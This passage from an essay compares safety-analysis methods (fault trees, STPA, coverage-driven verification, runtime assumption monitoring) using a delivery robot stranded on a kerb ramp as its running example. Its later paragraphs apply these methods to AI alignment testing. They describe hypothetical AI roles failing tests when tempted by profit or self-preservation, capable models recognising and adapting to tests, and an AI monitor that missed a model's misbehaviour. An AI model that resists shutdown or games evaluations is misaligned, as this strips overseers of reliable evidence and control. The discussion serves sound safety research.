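The two most common older methods are fault trees and failure-mode analysis. To build a fault tree, analysts start with a bad outcome and work down to combinations of events that could cause it, joined by "and" or "or". In failure-mode analysis, they start with each component and work up, listing how it could fail and what would follow. A fault tree could include "robot blocks the ramp", but only if someone had already identified this as a bad outcome. A failure-mode analysis would be less likely to include it, because a robot waiting at the spot designated on its map has no failed component.

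Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared all three methods. They randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven to analyse control software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They counted the different software safety requirements each method produced and measured how long each method took.

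Students using STPA identified more requirements but took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy students found them to understand or use. Students might also have found more requirements with a fault tree if they had spent longer on it. The number of requirements also doesn't show how many mattered or how many hazards everyone missed.

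Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They also report that in some cases the system had already had an accident the analysts did not know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. Such tests are persuasive because the analysts cannot rely on hindsight, but Leveson and Thomas's handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details. In one comparison that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner summarise, Leveson and colleagues used STPA to analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had missed, especially ones involving software and people. The researchers had developed STPA themselves, which is a reason for caution.

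The disagreement about cost may come partly from differences in analysts' experience and partly from what people count. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner timed beginners doing an analysis, whereas Leveson and Thomas emphasise the savings from avoiding late redesign, which a classroom experiment cannot measure. But even people who favour STPA describe it as laborious. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which proposes STPA for software with machine-learning components, notes that it needs experts and is used mainly in fields such as aviation. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) acknowledges that newcomers can get stuck looking for causes, and offers a more formal structure that helps them find gaps.

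Language models could do some of this work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them to produce and manage the many documents involved in an analysis. A model could probably suggest that wheelchair users need kerb ramps, but it would be less help with needs and habits that nobody has written down.

### Applications to trained systems

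Researchers have begun to adapt STPA to systems that learn. *RL-STPA* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to act. The steps of an ordinary STPA analysis correspond clearly to components that engineers have designed. A trained neural network has no component labelled "keep ramps clear" for an analyst to inspect, so the paper reinterprets the steps.

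Other applications focus on the people around the machine. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) covers operators who receive late or unclear information, misunderstand how the system behaves, or follow faulty instructions. The remedies include interface changes and requests for confirmation, and engineers can word the requirements so they can be tested.

*E-LENS* (2025) extends STPA to the ethics of AI, with losses such as the loss of fairness. The choice of losses is more contentious here, because people disagree about what is fair much more than about what counts as a collision. The analysts have to adopt some definition of fairness before they can look for ways to violate it, and if they choose the wrong one, they will protect the wrong thing even if they do the analysis carefully.

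These applications show that people can carry out the steps on learning systems. To find out how many hazards people miss, researchers would need more tests like the ones with undisclosed accidents.

### Testing combinations of conditions

An analyst may think of wheelchairs, ramps and traffic lights separately without imagining them together. Coverage-driven verification helps find such combinations. Hollander helped create the method, which became standard for testing computer chips, and makers of driverless cars now use it heavily. Testers list what can vary between situations, generate many simulated situations by combining values at random, and track which combinations they have tried. They then direct more tests at neglected areas or those with many failures.

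Suppose the robot's testers choose five dimensions: where it is, what it is doing, who is nearby, what the traffic lights show and what the weather is like. If each has five possible values, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Testers who want only to try every pair of values can manage with 25 well-chosen tests. But Ackerman's situation combines four particular values: on a ramp, waiting, wheelchair user, lights about to change. Only one combination in 625 has all four, so 25 such tests would have about a 4% chance of including it. With 2,000 random tests, the chance would be

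1 − (624/625)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Real systems have far more dimensions, and Hollander says that verification is never complete. The aim is to reduce as much risk as possible each week with the people and computers available.

Once a test has generated the situation, the software that checks the results still has to recognise a problem. A check for collisions alone would pass the robot on the ramp. Hollander recommends checking for precursors to harm as well, such as two vehicles nearly colliding. For the robot, a useful check might be whether anybody is still in the road when the traffic starts to move. This would flag Ackerman's case even if nobody had thought of ramps as a hazard.

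Random mixing cannot supply a missing dimension either. If the simulated pedestrians all walk, a million tests will not include a wheelchair. After two delivery robots crashed into a bus shelter in March 2026, GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) described research on why clean glass is harder to see than a dirty surface. A tester might well vary the weather and the crowds without thinking to vary how clean the glass is. Hollander advises testers to generalise from each discovery, for example from the stationary robot to a driverless car that stays put in a tsunami. They should also test just beyond the conditions a system is meant for, such as when snow starts to fall on a car designed for snow-free roads. STPA can supply dimensions and checks that the testers had not considered.

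Another Foretellix post proposes the same method for testing the alignment of AI models. The dimensions might be the model's role and what tempts it to misbehave. In an invented table, an AI chief executive tempted by profit fails 0.5% of its tests, and an AI assistant tempted to preserve itself fails 1.1%. The lower rate is weak evidence that the chief executive is safer, because testers have run only 23% of its planned tests. If they had planned 1,000, the 0.5% would represent about one failure in 230 tests, and the true rate could plausibly be above 2%.

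Failure rates also become less informative if the model recognises tests. Testers can vary the details that reveal a test, but Foretellix calls this an arms race and accepts that varying them will not defeat a sufficiently capable model that is already misaligned. When testers stop finding new problems, the remaining risk may be acceptable, their methods may be missing problems that remain, or a capable AI may be adapting to the tests. In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), Hollander is much less confident that these methods can help with such deception than with ordinary bugs.

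### Checking assumptions during use

Engineers can also monitor whether an assumption still holds while the system is running. They have to write the assumption down, find something observable that would differ if it were false, and decide what should happen then.

The care-home lock depends on residents not sharing passwords. If a password opens the front door twice and its owner has not gone out in between, someone else is probably using it. The delivery robot depends on its map being accurate. If the map places it on level pavement but a tilt sensor registers a slope, the robot may be on the ramp. Boeing's redesigned MCAS monitors its two sensors in a similar way and does not activate when they disagree too much.

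Some monitoring can be slower and more general. Foretellix suggests recording how often an AI system meets each kind of situation in use, then comparing this with what the testers expected. Suppose they expected robots to meet a wheelchair user at one crossing in 10,000, but near a hospital it happens at one in 500. The testers would learn that they had tested too little for that area, even if nobody had written down an assumption about hospitals. If the expectations were badly wrong, the company might have to withdraw the system. Leveson recommends periodic audits and reviews of every change and incident, which can catch assumptions that have become false since the designers made them.

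A monitor needs evidence that the system does not rely on. At Warsaw, a monitor that read only the left leg's shock absorber would have indicated, as the braking software did, that the aircraft had not landed. Similarly, Anthropic's AI monitor missed most of what Mythos 5 did wrong when the monitor had access to the model's explanation.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose the robot's map is wrong at one crossing in 10,000, and a monitor detects 99% of these errors but also raises a false alarm at one in 1,000 correctly mapped crossings. Over 10,000 crossings, it would raise about one true alarm and ten false ones. Staff who have to respond to every alarm may soon stop taking them seriously.

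Designers also have to choose what the system does when an assumption fails, and analyse that response for hazards too. The obvious response for a small, slow robot is to stop and call for help, but if it stops whenever the monitor detects that its map might be wrong, it may stop on a kerb ramp.
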